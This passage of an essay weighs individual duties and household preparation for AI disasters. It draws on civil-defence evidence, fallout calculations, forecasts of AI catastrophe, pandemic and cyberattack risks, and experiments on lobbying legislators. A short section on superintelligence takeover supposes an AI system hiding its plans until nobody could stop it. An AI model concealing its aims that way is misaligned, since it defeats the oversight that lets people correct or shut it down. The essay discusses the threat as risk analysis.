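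She also argues that calculating the expected value of each act leads to the wrong verdicts about how people live. Ms Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, often goes away for weekends and takes her SUV for a drive most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and occasionally drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods to go hiking. If one of Green's trips produces as much pollution and pleasure as one of Lavish's drives, then by this calculation either both are wrong or neither is. A defender of the calculation can point out that Lavish does wrong far more often, but most people would say Green's hiking trip is not wrong at all.

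Nefsky concludes that the duty is what Kant called an imperfect one, which requires people to do enough over time but not to perform any particular act. If people have such a duty about AI, someone can ignore this week's appeal to phone Congress without doing wrong, but may fail in the duty if they never help over many years when they easily could have.

Other philosophers base individual duties on belonging to a group. Placani, in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, argues that everyone who emits greenhouse gases belongs to a group that is collectively responsible for the harm, and that this gives each member a duty to emit less. Sinnott-Armstrong rejects such arguments. If everyone at an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, he thinks one more traveller who talks loudly does nothing wrong, because those passengers would have missed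 their flights anyway. He also rejects "What if everyone did that?" as a test of whether an act is wrong, because it would be a disaster if nobody had children, but it isn't wrong for one couple to have none.

Crediting each member with an equal share of what the group achieves does not work either. Kagan describes five people who together save 25 lives when four could have done it. An equal share credits each of them with five lives, so any one of them could justify staying instead of leaving to save one other person who will otherwise die. But if she leaves, all 26 people live. A new recruit may make the same mistake by taking credit for work that the next applicant would have done. Likewise, a campaign with plenty of volunteers may have less claim on someone than a neighbour who has nobody else to help him.

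People can also have reasons to join in that don't depend on the result. A voter may want to show support for a candidate, or think that citizens owe each other a share of the work of self-government. Such reasons are strongest when taking part demands little. In a separate paper, Budolfson defends the principle that nobody has to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile. That would excuse a nurse from giving up her job for a campaign she knows to be hopeless, but not from writing a letter that takes an hour and that she does not know to be futile.

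## Whether civil defence advice protected people

The effect of protective advice is easier to check than the effect of letters to politicians. Nobody can count the disasters that letters have prevented, but investigators can visit a bombed street and record who was in a shelter and who died. Most of this evidence is about the shelters rather than the advice, though. Advice saves a life only if someone follows it and would not have taken the same precaution without it.

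### Bombs on Britain

During the Second World War, British scientists compared casualty rates for people in different kinds of shelter. *A comparison of the numbers of casualties caused by German bombs*, by Blake, Douglas and colleagues, gave rates for people in the open, in ordinary houses and in Anderson shelters, which were half-buried steel huts. They standardised the rates because a bomb on a crowded street hurts more people than one on a park, however good the shelters are. In *The relative effectiveness of various types of shelters against flying bomb attacks* (1945), the Ministry of Home Security analysed a survey of Wandsworth, in London, that covered every shelter within 170 feet of a flying bomb explosion. This avoided relying only on survivors' accounts, which would make almost any shelter look good.

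John Baker, the engineer who designed the Morrison shelter, a steel table with space for people to shelter underneath, reported on 119 people who were in these shelters when bombs completely demolished their houses. Three of them (2.5%) died. In another wartime study, the death rate in houses destroyed by flying bombs was about 24%. The houses and bombs were different, and with only three deaths the true rate for the shelters could easily be 1% or 7%, but even 7% would be much lower than 24%.

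Many people never used a shelter. History Hit's *10 Facts About Anderson Shelters* cites a 1940 survey in which only 27% of Londoners used an Anderson shelter. About a quarter of the population had no garden to put one in. Another 9% slept in public shelters and 4% in Underground stations, so most of the rest probably stayed in their houses. If a shelter prevents nine in ten deaths among the people inside, but only 27% of people are in one, total deaths fall by about a quarter. Shelters could also be dangerous. In March 1943, 173 people died in a crush on the steps of the Bethnal Green shelter, although no bomb had fallen there.

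### Distance and cover at Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The evidence from Japan is grimmer but more detailed. *Biological Effects*, a chapter of Glasstone and Dolan's handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), lists how many civilians were at different distances from the point beneath each explosion and how many of them died. Those figures give the percentage killed at each distance.

| Distance | Died in Hiroshima | Died in Nagasaki |
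|---|---|---|
| Under 0.6 miles | 86% | 88% |
| 0.6 to 1.6 miles | 27% | 34% |
| 1.6 to 3.1 miles | 2% | 1% |

Cover made a large difference at any given distance. Among people at Hiroshima's schools, the distance at which half survived was 1.3 miles outdoors and 0.45 miles indoors. The area in which someone was more likely to die than live was therefore about eight times as large outdoors as indoors. Reinforced concrete generally gave even more protection. Investigators studied 1,600 people who had been in reinforced concrete buildings between 0.3 and 0.75 miles from the explosions, where 90% to 100% of those in the open died. The bombs killed 8% outright in lightly damaged buildings and 14% in moderately damaged ones, but 88% died in severely damaged ones.

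These people had no useful warning and were indoors by chance, so the figures measure the effect of cover, not of advice. Glasstone and Dolan think fewer would have died if people had been forewarned and had known which parts of a building were safest. Preparing for a different kind of attack may have increased the deaths, because thousands of Hiroshima's schoolchildren were outdoors that morning clearing firebreaks to protect against incendiary raids.

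### The flash and the glass

*Duck and Cover* relied on the gap between the flash of an explosion and its blast. The same gap occurred in February 2013, when a meteor exploded high above the Russian region of Chelyabinsk with the energy of roughly 500,000 tons of TNT. Many people went to their windows to look at the trail. The blast arrived more than a minute after the flash and blew in windows across the city of Chelyabinsk. About 1,500 people sought medical help, mostly for cuts from glass, but nobody died. Yulia Karbysheva, a teacher who did not know what the flash was, told her 44 pupils to get under their desks. She stayed standing and the glass badly cut her arm, but none of the children were cut.

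One classroom is weak evidence by itself, but the danger from window glass in a blast is well understood. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Response Planning* (2009) warns that a nuclear flash could draw people to their windows just before the blast breaks the glass. In the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, glass caused most of the injuries outside the destroyed building, some of them several blocks away.

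A nuclear explosion allows less time than the meteor did. FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* considers a ten-kiloton bomb (equal to 10,000 tons of TNT) exploding at ground level in an American city. Buildings would be seriously damaged out to about a mile, and flying glass would be dangerous from there to about three miles. People in this outer ring would have about 5 to 15 seconds to get away from windows. The ring covers about 25 square miles, eight times the area inside it, so ducking could help in most of the damaged area. Ducking would prevent cuts and some burns but few deaths, since most people in the ring would survive anyway.

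### Fallout and the first two days

Fallout is the nuclear danger against which ordinary people can do most. The rule that its radiation drops to a tenth whenever the time since the explosion multiplies by seven comes from this formula:

*R(t) = R₁ × t^−1.2*

Here *t* is the number of hours since the explosion, *R₁* the dose rate at one hour and *R(t)* the rate at time *t*. Shapiro, Harvey and Peterson (1986), in *Radioactive Fallout*, use the tenfold rule for about the first six months. Adding up the rate between hour *a* and hour *b* gives the total dose outdoors:

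*dose = 5 × R₁ × (a^−0.2 − b^−0.2)*

Suppose the dose rate is 3 gray an hour one hour after the explosion. The gray measures how much radiation energy the body absorbs. Someone outdoors from hour 1 to hour 49 receives 5 × 3 × (1 − 0.46), or about 8 gray. A shelter divides that dose by its protection factor. The outcomes below are based on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's estimates for healthy adults without medical treatment.

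| Place | Protection factor | Dose (gray) | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 1 | 8.1 | Nearly everyone dies |
| Wooden house, ground floor | 3 | 2.7 | Between 5% and 50% die |
| Basement of a house | 10 | 0.8 | Under 5% die, and some vomit |
| Middle of a large concrete building | 100 | 0.08 | No immediate illness |

The person outdoors receives 60% of the dose in the first six hours, so getting inside quickly matters. If the fallout had arrived after ten minutes instead of an hour, they would have received roughly another 6.5 gray before the first hour was over. Someone who came out at hour 49 and then lived outdoors on the same spot for six months would still receive another 4 gray. A dose spread over months does less harm than a sudden one, but people would still have to leave a badly contaminated area eventually.

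Nobody has tested this in a modern city, so the estimates rest on weapons tests, measurements of buildings and calculation. More recent work on American homes gives similar results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *IND Tech Basis* puts the ground floor of a vinyl-sided, two-storey house at a protection factor of 2 to 4 and its basement at 22 to 46. A car has a protection factor of only 1.2. The same advice therefore protects people better in some countries than in others. *Radiation emergency preparedness in the middle east* notes that the Gulf states are well placed because most of their buildings are concrete.

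People can easily buy the wrong equipment for fallout. Its main danger is gamma radiation from dust on the ground and roofs, which passes through respirators and protective suits.

### Three women in York

A shelter protects people only if they can bear to stay inside it. *How to Survive a Nuclear War* (Young, 2018) describes how York's Civil Defence Committee tested the advice in the Home Office's 1963 booklet in March 1965. Three women from the local Civil Defence Corps volunteered to spend 48 hours in a room measuring nine feet by thirteen. They were meant to spend the first seven hours in an inner shelter of doors and sandbags, three feet by five, but they came out half an hour early with cramps.

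They had brought knitting and a set of James Bond novels, but for the rest of the day they did almost nothing except eat, sleep and take painkillers. Recorded news bulletins made them feel more alone. When a technical fault cut one bulletin short, they were afraid for the next three hours. Newspapers reported hallucinations, though the organisers thought there was little truth in these stories.

All three participants lasted the two days, but they were healthy adults with no children to look after, and they knew that Leeds had not been attacked. The booklet told families to prepare for at least a week. The trial also did not measure radiation, so it showed only that people could, with difficulty, put up with the advice for a weekend.

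The decay formula can show whether the inner shelter was worth the cramps. It offered three times as much protection as the room around it. If the room had a protection factor of 10, a person in the worked example above would receive 0.81 gray by staying in the room the whole time, or 0.47 gray by spending the first seven hours in the inner shelter. Coming out half an hour early would add less than 0.01 gray, so the women lost almost no protection by stretching their legs. An adviser who knew this could have given them a rule that was easier to bear.

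### Staying inside or running away

After a nuclear explosion, many people would want to flee. *Analyzing Evacuation Versus Shelter-in-Place Strategies After a Terrorist Nuclear Detonation* (Wein, Choi and Denuit) combines a fallout model with a traffic model to estimate the effects. In its scenario, a ten-kiloton bomb explodes at ground level in Washington during the day. Blast, burns and the first pulse of radiation kill about 80,000 people, whatever anyone does afterwards. Of the roughly 360,000 survivors without a vehicle, 42,600 die if they all leave immediately on foot. Sheltering in a basement or deep inside a large building prevents about a third of those 42,600 deaths, and sheltering elsewhere above ground prevents several thousand.

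After a nuclear attack, an estimated 54,600 survivors with a vehicle would die if only 10% of them sheltered in a basement and the rest drove off, but 23,100 would die if 90% sheltered. Each additional 10% persuaded to stay would therefore save about 4,000 lives on average. This is one of the few estimates of how many lives following advice would save across a whole city. The totals are uncertain, and Wein is more confident in the recommendation to shelter than in his death estimates, according to Gov1's *Study: Immediate evacuation not recommended in nuclear attack*. The totals also depend on the city. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Study Calls for Sheltering-in-Place in the Event of Nuclear Attack* reports that the fallout would affect nearly ten times as many people in New York.

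Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory modelled a similar scenario for people in the Capitol. Fallout arrives about ten minutes after the explosion, and anyone who stays outside receives a potentially lethal dose within another 15 minutes. The building has a protection factor of at least 100. People who shelter there for an hour before leaving receive about 0.7 gray in total, almost all of it on the way out, while those who wait a day receive 0.17 gray. Walking south leads away from the blast damage but exposes people to nearly twice as much radiation as walking north, because winds at different heights have spread the fallout further south.

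Staying put is a poor rule for people whose building barely protects them from fallout. In *Determining optimal fallout shelter times following a nuclear detonation*, Michael Dillon of the Livermore laboratory estimated that good shelter could save between 10,000 and 100,000 people from a fatal dose, and calculated when people should move to better shelter. Science News' *In a nuclear attack, there's no avoiding the brutal math* explains that someone in a flimsy house should leave at once if they could reach an adequate shelter within five minutes. If the journey takes 15 minutes, they have up to half an hour to find a better place, according to Live Science's *Nuclear Attack Aftermath*.

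FEMA nevertheless tells everyone to "Get Inside, Stay Inside, Stay Tuned", normally for 12 to 24 hours, and acknowledges that it simplified this advice on purpose. That is probably the right choice. Dillon's rule saves more lives if people know their house's protection factor and the distance to a better shelter, but few would know either, and those who misjudged them could be outdoors at the worst moment.

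### Where shelter stops helping

Very few people within half a mile of the ten-kiloton bomb in FEMA's scenario would survive, except perhaps those in places such as underground car parks and subway tunnels. A basement fallout shelter would not protect people if the house above it had collapsed and caught fire.

In a general nuclear war, protection could still save people far from the targets. Shapiro and colleagues calculated that a one-megaton bomb exploding at ground level could expose 1,300 square kilometres to at least 4.5 gray over two days. For people in basements with a protection factor of 10, the area where they would receive that dose shrinks to 130 square kilometres. But in a model they cited of an attack on about 1,000 American population centres, fallout of at least 5 gray in a week covered about a fifth of the country, including nearly all of the northeast. Survivors there could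 not simply walk out of the contaminated area after two days.

Bombs that explode high in the air leave little local fallout, so fallout shelters can't prevent most of the deaths these bombs cause. *Casualties Due to Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* estimates that a 100-megaton attack on American city centres would kill between 14 million and 56 million people, depending mainly on how far the fires spread. Survivors might have no hospitals, fuel or harvest. Smoke from burning cities could also block sunlight and ruin crops around the world, and two weeks of tinned food would protect people only briefly from the resulting famine. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people.

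### Earthquakes, storms and emergency kits

Ordinary disasters happen often enough to provide better evidence. Earthquake drills teach people to drop to the floor, get under a table and hold on. This is sensible in a building that stays up, where most injuries come from falls and falling objects, but little use in one that collapses. When an earthquake hit Christchurch, New Zealand, in February 2011, 115 of the 185 people who died were in one office building that collapsed. Better enforcement of building rules might have saved more of them than any drill.

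The evidence is stronger for warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2005) compared American tornadoes before and after the weather service installed better radar, which improved its warnings. Allowing for other differences between the storms, they found about 45% fewer deaths and 40% fewer injuries afterwards. People who are warned also need somewhere safe to go. After the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991, Bern and colleagues (1993) surveyed what had happened to 1,123 people. Nearly 22% of those who had not reached a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who had reached one survived. The difference is too large to dismiss, although the survey was not random and people who lived near a strong building may have been better off in other ways.

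There is much less evidence for household kits. Heagele (2016) looked for evidence that disaster supply kits help the people who own them and found hardly any, even though governments recommend them almost everywhere. Such evidence would be hard to collect because researchers would need to know what each family owned before the disaster, and families who prepare carefully probably differ from others in many ways besides owning a kit. Heagele later helped develop a questionnaire for measuring household preparedness, which is a necessary first step.

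Nobody knows how much advice to buy a kit achieves, because studies are lacking, though kits can still be useful to people who have no water. Many families already own much of the contents. The 2013 American Housing Survey found that about four in five households had enough food for three days, but only just over half had three gallons of water per person. Telling people to store water would therefore change more than telling them to store food. Some people need medical supplies more than either. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households, whose members attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. Spare insulin, or a battery for a breathing machine, might have helped those patients more than stored food.

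### What the successful advice had in common

The clearest success came from family tradition rather than a government leaflet. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami reached the Indonesian island of Simeulue minutes after the earthquake, but killed only seven of its roughly 78,000 people. A tsunami had killed many islanders in 1907, and families had since taught each generation to run to the hills if the ground shook hard and the sea drew back. The islanders knew the hazard, the earthquake gave them a warning, and the action was simple and suited to the danger. On the nearby mainland, where few people knew the rule, well over 100,000 died.

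In Japan's tsunami of March 2011, people died when their response did not suit the danger. Teachers in the city of Kamaishi had trained children to run for high ground and to keep climbing if a place looked unsafe, and all but five of nearly 3,000 pupils survived. Yet more than 100 people in the same city died at a disaster prevention centre on low ground, which residents had used for evacuation drills because it was easy to reach. At Okawa primary school, further south, the staff had a warning and enough time to escape, but they had not decided beforehand where to go. They kept the children in the playground for most of an hour while they discussed it, and the tsunami killed 74 pupils, although there was a hill behind the school.

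A warning can reach nearly everyone and still leave them without a plan. This happened in Hawaii in January 2018, when an official mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming missile to phones across the state. It told people to seek shelter immediately and said that it was not a drill. The correction came 38 minutes later. The state had resumed testing its attack siren only the month before, and had told residents to expect about 12 to 15 minutes' warning of a real missile. Some people hid in bathrooms, others drove around looking for shelter, and at least one parent lowered children into a storm drain, which would have protected them from fallout much better than a car. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed tweets about the alert and found that one theme was not knowing what to do. We can't infer from the false alarm how many people would have survived a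 real attack.

People need a warning, the right knowledge and a suitable place all at once, so the chances multiply. Suppose that 90% of a city's people receive a warning, 60% of those know what to do, and 70% of those can reach a good shelter in time. Only 38% are then protected. Teaching 90% of those warned what to do would raise the figure to 57%. Advice alone can't improve the other two numbers, which depend on sirens, phones and buildings.

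## Which AI disasters leave room for preparation

People who prepare for an AI disaster and people who call this pointless mostly agree that nothing they could buy would help if everyone died. They disagree about how likely a disaster is to leave survivors.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters about catastrophe and extinction separately. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events a short time ahead. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 were left. The median forecasts below come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, and from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

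| Danger and forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 to 1 |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 to 1 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 to 1 |
| Engineered pathogens, biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 3 to 1 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 to 1 |

Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but it suggests that the AI experts expected about three in four AI catastrophes to leave survivors. The superforecasters were more hopeful, though they thought AI was much more likely than a pathogen or a nuclear war to kill everyone. Some participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources killing them. Others replied that an AI pursuing its own purposes might make the planet uninhabitable,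 for example by cooling it.

For a household deciding whether to prepare, the chance of a survivable AI catastrophe matters more than the chance of extinction. Suppose two people both see a 9% chance of a survivable catastrophe, but one puts extinction at 3% and the other at 50%. A respirator would help them in the same futures. The second person gains less from it, because she expects fewer years of life afterwards, but she still gains something. David Krueger writes in his essay for Imagining the Digital Future that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct, which is true but doesn't apply to the catastrophes people could survive. Preparation is pointless only for someone who thinks nearly every AI disaster would kill everyone. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has little reason to buy a respirator, because he puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's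 how AI could kill us all* (2026).

The gap also overstates how much preparation can do, because it counts a catastrophe that kills nine people in ten as survivable. But it leaves out every disaster that kills fewer than 10% of people, and these are the most likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

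The same experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe, again with more than 10% of people dead, at 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. By 2030 the figures are 0.08% and 1%. They were not asked about extinction, so nobody can tell whether the gap has narrowed since 2022. A 2023 survey of AI researchers can't show this either, because it combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that survey's median answer as 5% and its mean as 16.2%.

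Other surveys sound more alarming partly because they define "catastrophe" more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* puts the figure for weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a family could live through that without needing emergency food.

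None of these forecasters has a record of being right about events decades away. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the danger at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling". The tournament rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, and those who did this best saw less danger and a wider gap between the chances of catastrophe and extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1.82% and of extinction at 0.088%, a ratio of about 21 to 1. They may have scored well simply because they knew one another's opinions.

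### Takeover by superintelligence

A household would probably have no warning of a takeover, since a system planning one would have good reason to hide it until nobody could stop it. Nothing on Norman's list would help, as he says himself. Any survivors would more likely be people who already lived far from everyone else than people with two weeks of tinned food. If people regained control of the system after a few weeks, most families would experience the takeover as a long failure of services, and could prepare for it as they would for any other.

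Only a government could order a company to shut down a dangerous system. A student columnist in The Progressive complains that AI companies in California have 15 days to report a catastrophe and that no public body has the power to act on the report. However, the deadline is 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the federal government does have some power to act. In June 2026 it used an export-control directive to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. But export law is poorly suited to an emergency that begins inside an American data centre, and the columnist is right that Congress would be slow to pass a better law during the crisis.

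### An engineered pandemic

Families might have several weeks' warning of a pandemic. China first reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan ten weeks before the World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic. That was long enough to buy food, though respirators were soon hard to find. Families would have less warning if an attacker released a pathogen in several airports at once, and none if the pathogen spread undetected.

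AI has probably made such an attack more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 experts' estimates of the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most experts did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team on a test by April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, the 1.5% estimate now applies, unless the test exaggerates how much AI would help someone working in a laboratory.

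The half-mask Norman recommends takes P100 filters, which by the American standard must stop at least 99.97% of test particles about 0.3 micrometres across, roughly the hardest size to catch. Smaller particles are easier to trap because they drift into the fibres. The filters therefore stop airborne viruses and bacteria, as well as smoke and dust. The mask's weak point is its seal against the face. American workplace regulators assume that a half-mask cuts exposure only tenfold, even for trained workers whose masks have passed a fit test, although many people get far better protection. A beard lets air in round the edge. To check the seal, the wearer covers the filters and breathes in, which should pull the mask against the face.

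Particle filters do not stop gases such as carbon monoxide, and a mask cannot supply oxygen. A half-mask leaves the eyes uncovered, and the wearer has to take it off to eat. Most also let breath out through an unfiltered valve, so they protect the wearer better than they protect other people from an infected wearer.

A tenfold cut in exposure does not always mean a tenfold cut in infections. A common model is:

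*chance of infection = 1 − e^(−d)*

Here *d* is the average number of infectious doses a person breathes in. Someone who would breathe in half a dose on a bus has a 39% chance of infection without a mask and a 5% chance with one that cuts the dose tenfold. A nurse who would breathe in ten doses on a crowded ward is almost certain to be infected without the mask and still has a 63% chance with it. The mask is therefore most useful to people who can also avoid crowds.

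Trials show that a mask's protection depends heavily on when people wear it. Radonovich and colleagues (2019) compared N95 respirators with medical masks among 2,862 American health workers. Flu infections were about equally common in both groups, occurring in 8.2% of workers' seasons with N95s and 7.2% with medical masks. The workers wore the masks only near patients with respiratory illness, so they could catch flu elsewhere. There seems to be no comparable trial of reusable half-masks among the public. Laboratory tests clearly show that these masks filter the air, but nobody knows how many infections they would prevent in a family over months.

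Governments and companies can do far more to stop an attack than a family can do to survive one. The biosecurity experts also estimated the yearly risk of a large epidemic if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required firms selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

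### Cyberattacks on power, payments and hospitals

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were combining cheap AI models with software originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. These agents search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploited were all familiar, and the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

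The FBI then warned on December 5 of AI cyberattacks on government and other critical sectors around the world. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that hackers had used a tool called ARTEX since at least August against organisations in energy, healthcare, finance and other sectors. The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order, but it was describing hacking tools, not AI that far exceeds human ability.

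Both agencies were mainly advising organisations. The FBI wants organisations to cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, then have staff review the response (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). A bank's customers can't do this for it. They can keep their own software up to date, but they may first learn of an attack on the payment network when their cards don't work.

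Past cyberattacks suggest how long a household would have to cope. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. After criminals attacked the American company Change Healthcare in February 2024, many pharmacies could not process insurance claims for weeks, and some patients had to pay full price for their medicine or go without it. A few days' water and cash would cover a power cut like Ukraine's, and a spare month of medicine would cover much of a disruption like the one at Change Healthcare.

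Stored supplies cannot replace a cancelled operation, so patients depend on their hospital's security and on the government that funds or regulates it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* expects AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Storing more supplies would make sense for people who expect long failures, but the warnings so far describe faster attacks and stolen data, not blackouts lasting months. Officials attribute most recent US outages to technical faults.

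### Impersonation fraud

Fraud is the most common of these dangers and the easiest to guard against. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about $60 for every American. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with imitated voices and faces among the main reasons. These totals include many crimes other than AI fraud.

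The only warning is usually the request itself, which is urgent and involves money. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received such a request and suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with fakes of his colleagues and sent the criminals about $25 million. The FBI now recommends that a person approve payments, but a person approved the payments at Arup. Ringing a colleague on a number he already had would probably have exposed the fraud, and Norman's rule should work for families for the same reason. The rule fails if the thief has taken over the relative's phone or the victim is too frightened to ring.

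Banks can delay suspicious payments, and governments can make them share the losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of bank transfer scams, up to £85,000. This rule gives banks an incentive to stop fraud, which a family agreement can't do.

### Unrest and war

Riots and wars often follow days or months of tension, but people tend to notice the tension without knowing when to act. Food at home lets a family stay indoors during a riot. In a war, protection depends on the weapon, and a missile may allow only minutes to reach cover. It is up to governments to calm crises between nuclear powers, run warning systems and build public shelters.

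AI could also help a government repress its own citizens. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. There might be years of warning, but the main thing a household could do is emigrate, which few people can do easily. Courts, elections and a free press would protect far more people than emigration would.

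### When a $400 kit or a $39,000 shelter pays

A pandemic is the case in which expensive equipment has most to offer, and a calculation can show how likely one must be to justify the expense. American government departments value a measure that saves lives at about $13 million or $14 million per death prevented. They call this the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. A purchase then breaks even when:

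*fall in one person's risk of death = cost / value of a statistical life*

At $13 million, a $400 kit with a respirator, goggles and two weeks' supplies must cut its owner's risk by about 3 in 100,000 (400 / 13,000,000). Ulrik Horn's planned $39,000 home shelter must cut it by 3 in 1,000, or by a quarter of that for each person if four people share it. The actual fall in risk is:

*fall in risk = P × D × e*

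*P* is the chance of a severe pandemic while the equipment still works, *D* is the chance that an unprotected person would die in it, and *e* is the share of that risk of death the equipment removes. Suppose a severe pandemic is one that kills 10% of people, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. The superforecasters' 0.8% for engineered pathogens is about 0.1% per decade if spread evenly over the years to 2100, and the biorisk experts' 3% is about 0.4%.

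If the experts' figure is right, a kit that lasts ten years and halves the danger lowers its owner's risk by 0.004 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0002, or 20 in 100,000. That reduction is worth 0.0002 × $13 million = $2,600, more than six times the kit's price. The table repeats this calculation under other assumptions.

| Chance of a severe pandemic in ten years | Kit that removes 10% of the danger | Kit that removes 50% | Shelter for four that removes 90% |
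|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $130 | $650 | $4,680 |
| 0.4% | $520 | $2,600 | $18,720 |
| 1% | $1,300 | $6,500 | $46,800 |
| 5% | $6,500 | $32,500 | $234,000 |

The kit is worth its cost unless the pandemic is very unlikely and the protection is also poor. The shelter is worth its cost once the chance of the pandemic reaches 0.83%, about twice the experts' figure, or 1.35% at Horn's full first-year cost of $63,000. If everyone in the family already has a respirator that halves the danger, the shelter can remove only another 40% of the original danger, and the chance must be about 3% to justify the full cost. These figures assume that the shelter removes 90% of the danger, which is generous because the filters are unproven and the family must be inside before any of them is infected.

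Two assumptions could make the shelter worth buying. The first is that AI has multiplied the danger fivefold, as the biosecurity experts judged for smaller epidemics, which would raise the chance from 0.4% to 2%. But the tournament's experts were looking as far ahead as 2100 and may already have allowed for AI. The second is that the pandemic would be much deadlier. If a release of mirror bacteria would kill half of all people, for instance, a 0.17% chance of it would be enough to justify the shelter. Whether to buy one therefore depends on the probability of a particular kind of disaster, which nobody can estimate well.

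*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a more cautious estimate. It calculates that if AI greatly increased the number of science graduates able to make dangerous viruses, attacks by individuals might cause an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year. Among eight billion people, that adds 1.5 in 100,000 to each person's risk over ten years. Halving that added risk is worth about $100, enough to buy a respirator but not the whole kit.

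These calculations leave out the kit's uses outside AI disasters. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated about a one-third chance per decade of a pandemic from any cause that kills more than a million people, based on four such outbreaks in the past century. One million deaths is about 1 person in 8,500, so halving the danger from an ordinary pandemic of that size is worth roughly another $260. The food and water would also help in a storm or a power cut, and the mask in wildfire smoke. The calculations also leave out some costs, such as replacing old food and wearing a rubber mask for months. And the $13 million is an average for Americans, so a family that would have to miss a rent payment to buy a $400 kit is better off starting with bottles of tap water.

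## Whether citizens' pressure changes policy

A letter to a politician is useful only if it changes what the politician does, whereas a respirator protects its owner regardless of what others do. Researchers can test whether letters have this effect by choosing at random which legislators hear from their constituents, then comparing how the two groups vote.

### Emails and calls to legislators

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran an early test in New Hampshire, where a coalition was campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. As Magee (2020) describes in *Experiments in Advocacy*, Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software directed supporters' emails to only one group. He then compared the groups on two pivotal votes. The essay *Writing Your Representatives* puts the difference at 20 percentage points, from an average of about three emails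 per legislator. So few emails could plausibly matter there because each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and probably hears from few of them.

The true effect was probably smaller than the measured one. With 60 legislators in each group and opinion evenly divided, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about a quarter of the time. Estimates from small experiments also tend to be too high, because a modest effect stands out in them only when chance has made it look larger.

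Bergan guessed that telephone calls would work better than emails, in a conclusion reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). Bergan and Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2014) tested calls to Michigan's 148 state legislators during a campaign for a law against bullying in schools. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and immediately connected those who agreed to ask their legislator to support it. Legislators were due to get 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Sixty-five calls had no more effect than 22, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

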